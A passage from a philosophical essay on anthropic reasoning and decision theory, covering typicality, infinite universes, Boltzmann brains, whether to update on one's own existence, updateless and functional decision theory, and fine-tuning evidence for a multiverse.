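The other argument for the principle is that it helps observers be right. Azhar and colleagues borrow an example from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin that resembles Bostrom's dungeon. Everyone at a conference must bet £100 on the colour of their own hat, which they cannot see, and 80% of the hats are white. If they all bet on white, 80% of them win, compared with half on average if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white are ahead.

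The same reasoning applies to measurements. Suppose many observers measure a physical constant with an error of about 1%. Some assume they are typical and accept their readings, while others assume they are atypical, with readings that tend to be 10% too high, and correct for this. In the first group, 95% arrive at an estimate within 2% of the truth, compared with about three in a million billion in the second.

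This calculation assumes that the observers know which universe is actual and are uncertain only about their place in it. When the number of observers is also uncertain, maximising the *fraction* who are right no longer supports weighting each universe by its number of observers. In the example with a million observers or one, the expected fraction who are right is 1/2 whether everyone guesses the larger universe or the smaller. The expected *number* who are right is 500,000 if everyone guesses the larger and 0.5 if everyone guesses the smaller. So the million-to-one weighting suits someone who wants as many correct observers as possible, but not someone who cares about the proportion. The summing and averaging agents disagree about money for the same reason.

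Azhar and colleagues also argue that science could not continue without some assumption of typicality. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki accept a conclusion much like the one Bostrom found absurd. They hold that we know for certain only that our data occur at least once, and that our data cannot distinguish between theories that agree on this, however common or rare the data are under each theory. Azhar and colleagues compare this to drawing a white ball from one of two urns, one with two white balls in ten and the other with eight. Bayes's theorem lowers the probability that you chose the first urn from 1/2 to 1/5. If you used only what you know for certain, that the urn contained a white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2.

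Srednicki and Hartle later suggested testing each theory together with an assumption about where in the universe we are likely to be. Azhar and colleagues object that this approach can save almost any theory from refutation. For example, someone who wants to predict a background temperature of 5 degrees can just assume that we live in one of the rare places where people measure it.

### Adlam's case against indifference

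Besides the argument about betting, Adlam questions whether reason requires indifference at all. If someone drops a needle on a floor, we can calculate how likely it is to cross a crack between the boards by treating all the angles at which it might land as equally likely. We can also treat all the distances between its two ends, measured at right angles to the cracks, as equally likely, but this gives a different answer. The right choice depends on how the person drops the needle. If they don't aim, equal angles should predict the results well.

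But when the uncertainty is purely about location, as in the Dr Evil case, there is no such process, so nothing in the world can show that credence should be divided equally among observers rather than, for example, in proportion to their mass. Adlam adapts a case from the philosopher David Albert in which five copies of a person receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and food in proportion. They all wake a year later with very different masses and must guess their own number. If the copies count equally, "1" is the best guess because it is right for two of them, but if they count by mass, and mass is proportional to the number, "10" is best because it is right for 10/18 of the total mass.

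Azhar and colleagues answer a similar objection from Hartle and Srednicki with a thought experiment. A machine makes five clones of a person, puts them in rooms numbered in order of their creation, and destroys the original. A fair random process also gives each clone a second number from 1 to 5. The clones bet on both numbers, winning $10 for each correct guess and losing $1 for each mistake. The machine then clones each clone in the same way, and the process repeats for 100 rounds. For each kind of bet, 99.77% of the final clones come out ahead. A clone shown the two lists of numbers without labels could not tell which list came from the random process.

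On Adlam's view, a clone may be nearly certain of being in room 5, but should give each value of the random number a credence of 1/5. It is hard to see what could justify this difference, since the lists look alike to everyone. However, the 99.77% figure counts every clone equally, which is the assumption in dispute. Adlam and Barandes maintain that a constraint on such credences is meaningful only if its defender specifies an epistemic goal and shows how the credences serve it. Azhar and colleagues specify a goal that is natural for a scientific community, but they do not show that an individual who lacks it is irrational.

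Rejecting the principle has a drawback too, because it brings back Bostrom's problem. Adlam argues that purely self-locating information should never change one's credences about which world is actual, and applies this to multiverse theories. In a Big World, an astronomer has duplicates who share all her memories up to a measurement but then see different readings. She learns from her own reading only which duplicate she is, so it cannot support T1 over T2. Adlam notes that one could try to show that the credences in such cases are only superficially self-locating, but does not attempt this.

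UDT allows the astronomer to act on T1 without settling this dispute. *Anthropics without Reference Classes* recommends a related view, on which you identify with all your copies at once and judge hypotheses by ordinary prior probabilities. As a rule of belief, this seems to leave T1 and T2 equally probable in a Big World. An agent that counts its copies' gains can still distinguish the two theories when it acts, because a policy based on a reading of 2.7 affects far more people under T1.

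### Infinitely many observers

So far the numbers have been finite. Bostrom assumes this for simplicity, and Azhar and colleagues set infinite universes aside, although many current cosmological theories imply them. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) describes a multiverse in which space expands forever and new "bubble universes" with different physical constants keep forming inside it.

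*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* compares the resulting difficulty to fishing. If lakes contain finitely many fish, catching a big one is evidence that most of the fish in that lake are big. If every lake contains infinitely many big fish and infinitely many small ones, the fraction that are big is undefined. The same fish can be listed with nine big ones for each small one, or nine small ones for each big one, without leaving any out. Cosmologists call the lack of an agreed rule for defining such fractions the measure problem.

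SSA fails in a universe with infinitely many observers because it requires drawing one of them uniformly at random, which is impossible. SIA can fail even if every possible universe is finite. Suppose universe n has probability 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ observers, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. SIA multiplies each universe's probability by its number of observers, which always gives 1. Turning these products into credences requires dividing by their total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. SSA still works in this case because it doesn't change the original probabilities.

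Armstrong claims that the decision approach avoids these failures. Anthropic decision theory should work as it does in finite cases, he writes, if utilities are bounded *or* there are only finitely many options. The second condition is not enough. In the same set of universes, let an agent choose between doing nothing and an act that gives each instance $1 if n is odd and takes $1 from each if n is even. There are only two options. If the agent sums gains, the act is worth

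1/2 × 2 − 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 − … = 1 − 1 + 1 − …

The running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles, so the agent cannot compare the act with doing nothing.

Bounded utility gives an answer only if the bound applies to whole outcomes. Here, no instance gains or loses more than $1, but the sum is still undefined. If the agent averages within each universe, the act is worth 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/8 − … = 1/3, so the agent should accept. Even then, an agent with infinitely many options may have no best one. For example, if option n is worth 1 − 1/n, option n + 1 is always better. Guaranteeing a best choice therefore requires both of the conditions that Armstrong joins with "or".

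A bound on utility can also make an agent indifferent to things that seem to matter. Suppose its utility rises with the total gain but approaches a ceiling of 1. In a universe with infinitely many instances, giving each one $1 or $2 reaches the ceiling either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer the larger gift. Averaging the gains would distinguish the gifts, but when gains differ between instances, averaging over infinitely many of them requires a rule for defining fractions, which cosmologists also need.

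The agent that sums gains faces a case of a wider difficulty in ethics. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe a common view on which the value of an outcome is a sum over lives or events, with every location weighted equally. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that combining such a view with maximising expected value can lead to absurdity. An agent can keep its sums finite by giving less weight to locations that are harder to specify, as UDASSA does, but then it is no longer impartial.

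### Boltzmann brains

Bostrom could dismiss randomly formed observers because he thought ordinary ones greatly outnumbered them. Some cosmological theories imply the opposite. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious observer that forms by chance, usually with false memories, and typically dissolves almost at once. If the standard cosmological model holds forever, space will eventually be almost empty but will still fluctuate slightly. The chance that a brain will form in a given region is extremely small, but there is unlimited time. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, explains that the vast majority of beings in your subjective state would then be Boltzmann brains, so it seems you should be confident that you are one.

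Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, rejects such theories as "cognitively unstable". If one of them is true, your memories of the evidence for it are probably random, so you have no good reason to believe it. Don Page replied in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017) that conventional Bayesian reasoning can rule these theories out without Carroll's argument. Azhar and colleagues doubt this, because it requires that Page's readers could follow and check the reasoning even if they were Boltzmann brains.

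Azhar and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Carroll's. Suppose that under one theory everyone in your state is an ordinary observer, and that under another only one in a billion is. If you consider the theories equally probable, there is a one in two billion chance that the second is true and you are an ordinary observer. In every other case where the second theory is true, you are a Boltzmann brain and cannot do science. They say scientists should therefore not pursue the second theory, because it would be useless to them even if it were true.

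Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, finds serious difficulties in the existing responses to the Boltzmann brain problem and proposes limiting the domain in which the standard model applies. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem is not specific to any cosmology, because without a prior preference among hypotheses, observers would have to conclude that they were probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contained none. With a universal prior, like the one based on program length, they would consider themselves ordinary even if they knew the universe was full of Boltzmann brains.

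Adlam notes that few Boltzmann brains would survive to enjoy their winnings, so it is reasonable not to care about their bets. UDT reaches a similar result by considering the effects of the choice. Suppose the two theories have equal weight and the same number of ordinary observers, and an agent must decide whether to trust its instruments. The Boltzmann brains add nothing to the value of either policy because they vanish before their decisions can affect anything. An agent that sums gains therefore chooses as an ordinary observer would under both theories. An agent that averages over everyone divides the gains under the second theory by a billion, so it acts almost as if the first were true.

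A Boltzmann brain's feelings could still count. *Boltzmann brain decision theory* considers brains that last for several seconds and can make themselves a little happier by deciding to. Suppose ten seconds of pleasure is worth 1 unit and an hour of research is worth 1 million. Suppose also that there are a billion Boltzmann brains per ordinary observer, which all last ten seconds and decide as the agent does. Giving up the research loses 1 million units per ordinary observer, since it is lost under both theories, but the pleasure is worth 1/2 × 1 billion = 500 million. An agent that sums everyone's happiness should therefore stop working and think pleasant thoughts.

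The post limits this conclusion to moments when the agent is reasoning about Boltzmann brains. Becoming a happier person in general does not make any of the brains happier, because it only changes which of them are copies of you. One commenter disagreed, arguing that simpler algorithms are more common among Boltzmann brains, so a simple agent that always thinks happy thoughts determines what an unusually large number of them do. Another pointed out that a Boltzmann brain's thoughts are as likely to be false as true, so it is doubtful that many of them could follow the argument.

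## Whether to update on one's own existence and location

A UDT agent can decide whether to trust its instruments without forming a belief about whether it is a Boltzmann brain. Most people would still like to know whether they are one, and DiGiovanni (2024) argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that they can have a justified answer and may act on it, even where it leads to bets that look bad beforehand.

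Anthropic updating means revising the probabilities of whole universes based on one's existence and observations. SIA does this, and so does SSA if its reference class includes more than exact duplicates. DiGiovanni defends combining either rule with EDT, although the theorems that pair belief rules with decision theories match EDT with double halving.

### Counting the same copies twice

Briggs designed a pair of bets to exploit an evidential thirder, and DiGiovanni gives the calculations. In round numbers, Beauty can take one bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and another at each waking that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

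| Coin | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | +$17 | −$19 | −$2 |
| Tails | −$14 | +$6 + $6 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet gains $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, her SIA credence in tails is 2/3 and she counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values the second bet at

1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6 = +$1.67,

and takes that too. The waking bets do all the damage. Judged on Sunday, they lose $3.50 on average, and the first bet recovers $1.50 of this while making the remaining loss certain.

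SIA is not essential to the problem. In an example from Paul Christiano, you have a 50% credence in a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Christiano thinks you should clearly bet at odds of 99 to 1. Suppose that 1,000 copies of you are in this position across a large universe, and you want to maximise their total winnings. Everyone who sees "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. About 990 copies see "true" if the statement is true, and about 10 if it is false. An evidential agent that has already updated to 99% values accepting at

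0.99 × 990 × $1 − 0.01 × 10 × $1,000 = +$880.

Judged beforehand, the same policy has an expected value of 1/2 × $990 − 1/2 × $10,000 = −$4,505. The agent would accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1, or 99 squared, because the calculator's report counts twice, once in the agent's credence and again in the number of copies who see it. Christiano concludes that an EDT agent should calculate with its prior instead of updating.

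Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, considers such mistakes "surely-avoidable accounting errors" and has an example that makes them look worse. You have $10 for a charity. A lottery ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of paying $100, so it is worth $1. But you can also make copies of yourself with any memories you like. You consider buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies who remember everything up to this moment and nothing later. After a win, 1,001 instances would have your present experience, compared with one after a loss. If you adopt this plan, SIA gives winning a credence of

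(0.01 × 1,001)/(0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91,

so you expect the charity to get $91, and you buy the ticket.

One participant agreed that buying is a mistake but blamed EDT, because it chooses acts that would be good news. An agent that considered what buying would cause could update and still keep the $10. This diagnosis seems right for the lottery, since copying people cannot make a ticket win. It fits the calculator case less well, because nobody there acts to create evidence. The participant did not think the calculator bet was obviously wrong.

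### Why a losing plan need not involve a false belief

DiGiovanni accepts the arithmetic but denies that Beauty makes a mistake. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, and she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she cannot, she can only accept or decline on waking. She then thinks that tails is more likely than heads and that, if the coin landed tails, accepting is correlated with winning twice. DiGiovanni sees no reason to ignore either consideration. An agent might likewise want to commit to paying in counterfactual mugging, yet refuse if it first encounters the problem after the toss.

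One commenter compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red first and one that adds it last. Someone who follows both adds the red twice. DiGiovanni replied that SIA and EDT have different purposes, since SIA is about what the world is like and EDT is about how to choose.

That reply is correct but incomplete. Beauty's $1.67 is a true average, but it is taken per waking, like the average per exit that led the absent-minded driver to 0.53. She can therefore keep her credence in tails, but her goal is to make as much money as possible, so she needs a reason to maximise the average per waking.

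DiGiovanni also argues that the ex ante standard does not consistently favour EDT without anthropic updating. Conitzer had already used an example with coloured rooms to show that evidential halfers can be certain to lose money if they treat their choice in one room as evidence about their choice in the other. DiGiovanni adds a case in which people in the same situation may decide differently. Ten people are in a room with their eyes closed. God picks one at random and tosses a fair coin. After heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and after tails, everyone does. Anyone in red can take a deal that, in one version, pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails.

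A double halfer who finds herself in red still gives heads a credence of 1/2, because somebody wears red either way. If she cares only about her own money, she values the deal at 1/2 × $5 − 1/2 × $1 = $2 and accepts. But beforehand she has a 1/20 chance of winning and a 1/2 chance of losing, so this policy costs her 25 cents on average. SIA would lower her credence in heads to 1/11, as would SSA with all ten people in the reference class, so under either she would decline.

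She can make the same mistake even if she cares about everyone equally. If her accepting raises each other red-jacketed person's probability of accepting by r, she counts 1 + 9r losses after tails, so she declines only if r is above 4/9. To follow the best plan, she would have to update fully if the others' choices were independent of hers and not at all if they were certain to be the same as hers.

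DiGiovanni's most persuasive argument is that if a belief must produce good bets, how confident Beauty should be about a coin depends on how closely other people's choices follow hers, how much she cares about them, and whether she accepts CDT or EDT. Someone unsure about decision theory would have to be correspondingly unsure about the coin. DiGiovanni quotes Joe Carlsmith's remark that "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing" is not an attractive solution. The argument counts against choosing a credence for its effects on betting, but not against UDT, which leaves the weights unchanged and accounts for links between people's choices and concern for others when it evaluates a policy.

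### Grounds for updating that do not involve bets

DiGiovanni also tries to derive the update from ordinary conditional probability. Suppose universe w has n observers, k of whom observe what you observe. The probability that you would make this observation in w is the probability that you exist there, times the probability that you are one of the k given that you exist there. If you could equally well have been any of the n, the second factor is k/n.

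The first factor depends on how likely you were to exist. If your existence was guaranteed in any universe with suitable conditions, the product is k/n, as in SSA. If the probability of your existence was proportional to the number of observers, the product is proportional to k, as in SIA. A double halfer rejects the earlier step, holding that no draw took place because you were always going to be the person you are.

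A commenter complained that DiGiovanni assumes the draw without arguing for it. The post does present it only as a plausible alternative, and the equal shares rest on the kind of indifference principle that Adlam rejects. There are grounds for updating that do not involve bets, but they do not settle which rule to use, and defenders of updating disagree about it. DiGiovanni leans towards SSA with the widest reference class, while Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, argues that SIA is better and that we should consider accepting what it implies about the Presumptuous Philosopher.

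In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni questions using intuitive verdicts as evidence for a theory. Someone who assigns a high probability to winning a casino game because playing it feels right is reasoning backwards, since the probability was supposed to be a reason for playing. A similar objection applies to anyone who revises a credence because it leads to a bet that seems bad. But one can also hold, as a basic principle, that decisions should be optimal ex ante. DiGiovanni does not share this principle but admits to having no proof that those who do are wrong.

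### Agents that rewrite themselves

Replying in the comments on DiGiovanni's 2024 post, Dai considered an agent that expects its future self to update, or to have indexical preferences, and therefore to act against its present wishes. The agent may not want to fix a detailed policy now, because its future self will be better at working out what to do. Dai argued that if it can modify itself, it should instead make itself updateless and remove its indexical preferences. Its successors will inherit the change, so most moments of agency in the universe will belong to updateless agents. Dai found it strange that almost nobody would use a correct way of forming beliefs.

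An example from Dai shows why a selfish agent would want to change its preferences. You are about to be copied, and one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, you do not favour either copy, so you want the chooser to give the other copy two units. But a chooser who is still selfish will take the one unit.

DiGiovanni agrees that an agent in this position should modify itself. But it would become updateless relative to its beliefs at that time, which can already include anthropic updates. The later agents do not update because their predecessors committed them to this. DiGiovanni is under no such commitment, so it is unsurprising that a different way of deciding suits him. Dai acknowledged that this might be fine.

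DiGiovanni has the stronger argument. Dai's argument explains why updateless agents would become common and shows that making the commitment can be rational, but it does not show that an agent that has not committed should act as if it had. Similarly, most people who owe rent have signed a lease, but that does not give someone who hasn't signed one a reason to pay. Dai's argument even relies on the original agent's preferences being a good enough reason to become updateless.

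Dai then raised a harder question about human beings. Suppose you resolve that if updatelessness ever proves philosophically justified, you will adopt it relative to the beliefs you have today. You might later reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen, and that you didn't only because you happened not to know about the idea. You could then adopt updatelessness relative to your beliefs at fifteen instead. An agent with a fixed decision theory would not be tempted to do this, but people choose among decision theories by philosophical argument. DiGiovanni sees no mistake to correct, because the fifteen-year-old's perspective is not his own. That answers the question for someone who already identifies with their present beliefs, but it gives no independent reason to choose those beliefs over earlier ones.

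### Preferences about "me"

An agent with indexical preferences has its own reason to reject the ex ante standpoint, which is that it never wanted what is best from there. Dai had examined such preferences in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, is like this.
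- Its utility is a fixed function of what happens in the world, and the function contains a detailed description of the individual it favours.
- It starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and would have wanted to prevent themselves from refusing. The second kind has no such conflict, but people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves. A commenter suggested that people do not need such descriptions. A memory address refers to whatever data a computer holds there, and a brain might similarly contain a pointer to the person it belongs to. This would explain how someone can be selfish without a description, but if the person were copied, the same pointer would refer to a different person in each copy.

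If people are like the third kind of agent, they can respond to the conflict by freezing their preferences as they are now, or by treating the earlier changes as mistakes and undoing them. Someone who undoes all the changes is no longer selfish. Dai did not know which response was right, or whether people should do neither.

The copy who takes one unit of pleasure gets what she wants. Her earlier self, who cared equally about both copies, would object. Armstrong's consistency principle excludes cases where preferences change, so it cannot show that the copy is making a mistake. Anyone who thinks she owes something to her earlier self needs a further principle to justify that claim.

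Sometimes no earlier self existed, as with the people created in Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment. Armstrong holds that they should decide as if they had been copied from a common predecessor. DiGiovanni would reply that they have no reason to defer to the perspective of an imaginary predecessor.

The same gap appears in cosmology. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) need probabilities for whole universes that don't take the existence of life into account. They treat these probabilities as measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. They point out that the probabilities cannot be credences that someone once held, since it is hard to imagine an agent with no opinion on whether agents exist.

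A prior of this kind can define an ex ante standpoint that nobody ever occupied, but it supplies only probabilities, so the preferences must come from elsewhere. An impartial agent can use its own, because those preferences do not refer to the agent itself. A selfish agent must first decide what "me" refers to in a universe with ten people like it, or none. Armstrong's two kinds of selfishness differ on this and lead to different prices for the same coupon. The ex ante standpoint is therefore partly a matter of choice for selfish agents without a past.

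### Judging a choice by the disposition behind it

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions whether a disposition's success has any bearing on how to judge the choices that follow from it. He criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. FDT evaluates an act by what would happen if FDT recommended it.

Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since you can no longer avoid the blackmail. The same conflict arises in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If you can see the $1,000,000, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000,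 but FDT tells you to leave the extra $1,000.

Defenders of FDT reply that its followers end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on how we measure success. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes do better. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this, but even an engineer would avoid FDT in a world where someone punished agents for using it.

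His most awkward case concerns having children. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have one. A follower of CDT would remain childless and have a better life.

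This comparison includes only people who were born. If everyone in the childless man's family line had followed CDT, his father would have been childless too. The man prefers a miserable life to none, so the FDT policy is better for him if it really governs his father's choice. Schwarz can reply that the man already exists and that nothing he chooses now can change that. Schwarz and defenders of FDT disagree about which comparison is relevant to the man's choice, and counting who does better cannot settle that disagreement.

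Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than their decision theory. Suppose two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. A clone who cares equally about both sentences never does worse by staying silent, and does better if the other is silent too. Similarly, a proud person will refuse blackmail under CDT. But changing preferences does not guarantee coordination. If one clone confesses, the two serve ten years in total whatever the other does, so a clone who expects the other to confess has no reason to stay silent.

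### Evidence for other universes

Bets and dispositions seem irrelevant when someone wants to know whether other universes exist. Physicists have found that life seems to require very special physical conditions, which a single universe would be unlikely to have. Many people take this as evidence for a multiverse. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Roger White objected that more universes would make it more likely that *some* universe contains life, but not that *ours* does. Similarly, someone who sees a double six has no reason to think there were many earlier rolls.

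Isaacs and colleagues tested this objection against three rules for self-locating evidence. In their model, there is one universe with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3. Each universe holds at most one observer, in a room equally likely to be any of four colours. You find yourself in a black room. The table shows how much this observation multiplies the odds on four universes under each rule.

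| Rule | Every universe has an observer | Each has a 1/10 chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Double halving | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 |

When life is rare, all three rules favour the multiverse. SIA favours it equally when life is certain, so fine-tuning adds no support under SIA. Nor does it weaken the case, contrary to White's argument, because it reduces the expected number of observers by the same proportion under both hypotheses.

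Isaacs and colleagues also prove that other reasonable rules agree. Suppose each universe has a 1/10 chance of containing life. The probability that exactly one universe is inhabited is 0.1 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. An observer's evidence depends only on inhabited universes, so the observer cannot tell from it whether there is also an empty one. The evidence must therefore favour two universes over one by a factor of at least 1.8. The same reasoning works for any number of universes below 1/p, where p is the probability that a universe contains life. A second theorem covers larger numbers, provided that the evidence would not favour a single universe if every universe were certain to contain life.

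The proofs assume that universes are independent and have the same chances, and that an observer's evidence depends only on what is inside that observer's universe. The first assumption would fail if, say, a god ensured that at least one universe contained life. The authors stress that "there is no settled method" for reasoning from self-locating evidence. Where these assumptions hold, their results are a good reply to Hacking and White because they do not depend on choosing a rule for such reasoning.

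Double halving gives the right direction here, but it also makes any sufficiently detailed observation favour more universes, because it uses only the fact that someone makes the observation. Suppose a multiverse of 10^100 universes starts with a probability of one in a million. Reading one 410-page book of random letters would then make it almost certain. SSA avoids this problem but leads to the Doomsday argument.

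Some participants in a recent online dispute deny that self-locating evidence is a useful category. Their opponents describe a man who knows that he is one of two clones, one in California and the other in Paris, but doesn't know which. He seems to be uncertain about something other than what the world is like. A critic of the category replied that the man just faces two possibilities with no evidence for either, and ordinary probability gives each 1/2. The critic thought the category mixes sound reasoning like this with mistakes, such as updating on waking in Sleeping Beauty.

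The critic's answer does not remove the difficulty. Like Dr Evil, the man cannot tell which duplicate he is, and treating the two places as equally likely still needs a defence. *Questioning Self-Location* (BSPS) restates Adlam's view that a man who wants to benefit only duplicates without red hair should divide his credence equally among them.

But one cannot always discard self-locating evidence. In an example that Isaacs and colleagues adapt from Ruth Weintraub, one of three people sees a red light if a coin lands heads, and two do if it lands tails. Someone sees red either way, but as with Psy-Kosh's marbles, seeing it yourself is evidence about the coin, and here it makes tails twice as likely as heads. If a random process assigned the lights to three people who already existed, ordinary probability is enough to give this answer. The dispute is therefore about cases where observers come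 into existence already in their places, as in cosmology.

### Which reasons for not updating survive

None of this undermines the value of commitment, which DiGiovanni accepts. An agent that foresees a conflict with its later self should bind itself if it can. Doing so makes the agent updateless only about what it learns afterwards, so the value of commitment is no reason to ignore facts the agent already knows, such as its own existence.

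The double-counting charge also holds for agents that want the most money per experiment and whose copies decide together. But it is a reason to count the copies once, which a causal thirder also does. Updatelessness has the further advantage that choosing a whole policy can coordinate instances that would otherwise settle on a poor policy. Neither point shows that the thirder's credence is wrong.

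A third reason applies only to agents who still care about universes that the evidence has ruled out. They should keep giving those universes weight. DiGiovanni, by contrast, told Dai, "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds". No argument about probability can show that either attitude is mistaken.

An agent with all these reasons still needs a prior to keep, and Finnveden doubts that people have one. People work out their beliefs as they go, and those beliefs are often inconsistent. They would have to reason their way to a coherent prior, but learning from a proof can cause the same double counting as learning from a calculator.

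Suppose two mathematical statements each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and two copies of you each try to prove a different one. Each succeeds if the statement is true. Each copy that succeeds can bet that both statements are true, winning $1 if they are and losing $1.50 if not. After a proof, your credence that both are true is 1/2. If you assume that the other copy decides as you do, accepting the bet seems to be worth 1/2 × 2 × $1 − 1/2 × $1.50 = +$0.25. Before either attempt, planning to accept after a proof is worth 1/4 × 2 × $1 − 1/2 × $1.50 = −$0.25.

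Finnveden would like an account of which reasoning an agent may use to build its prior without making this error. One participant suggested that the danger might not arise for beliefs so basic that all correlated agents need them to make any decisions. Finnveden doubted that correlated agents would share basic beliefs.
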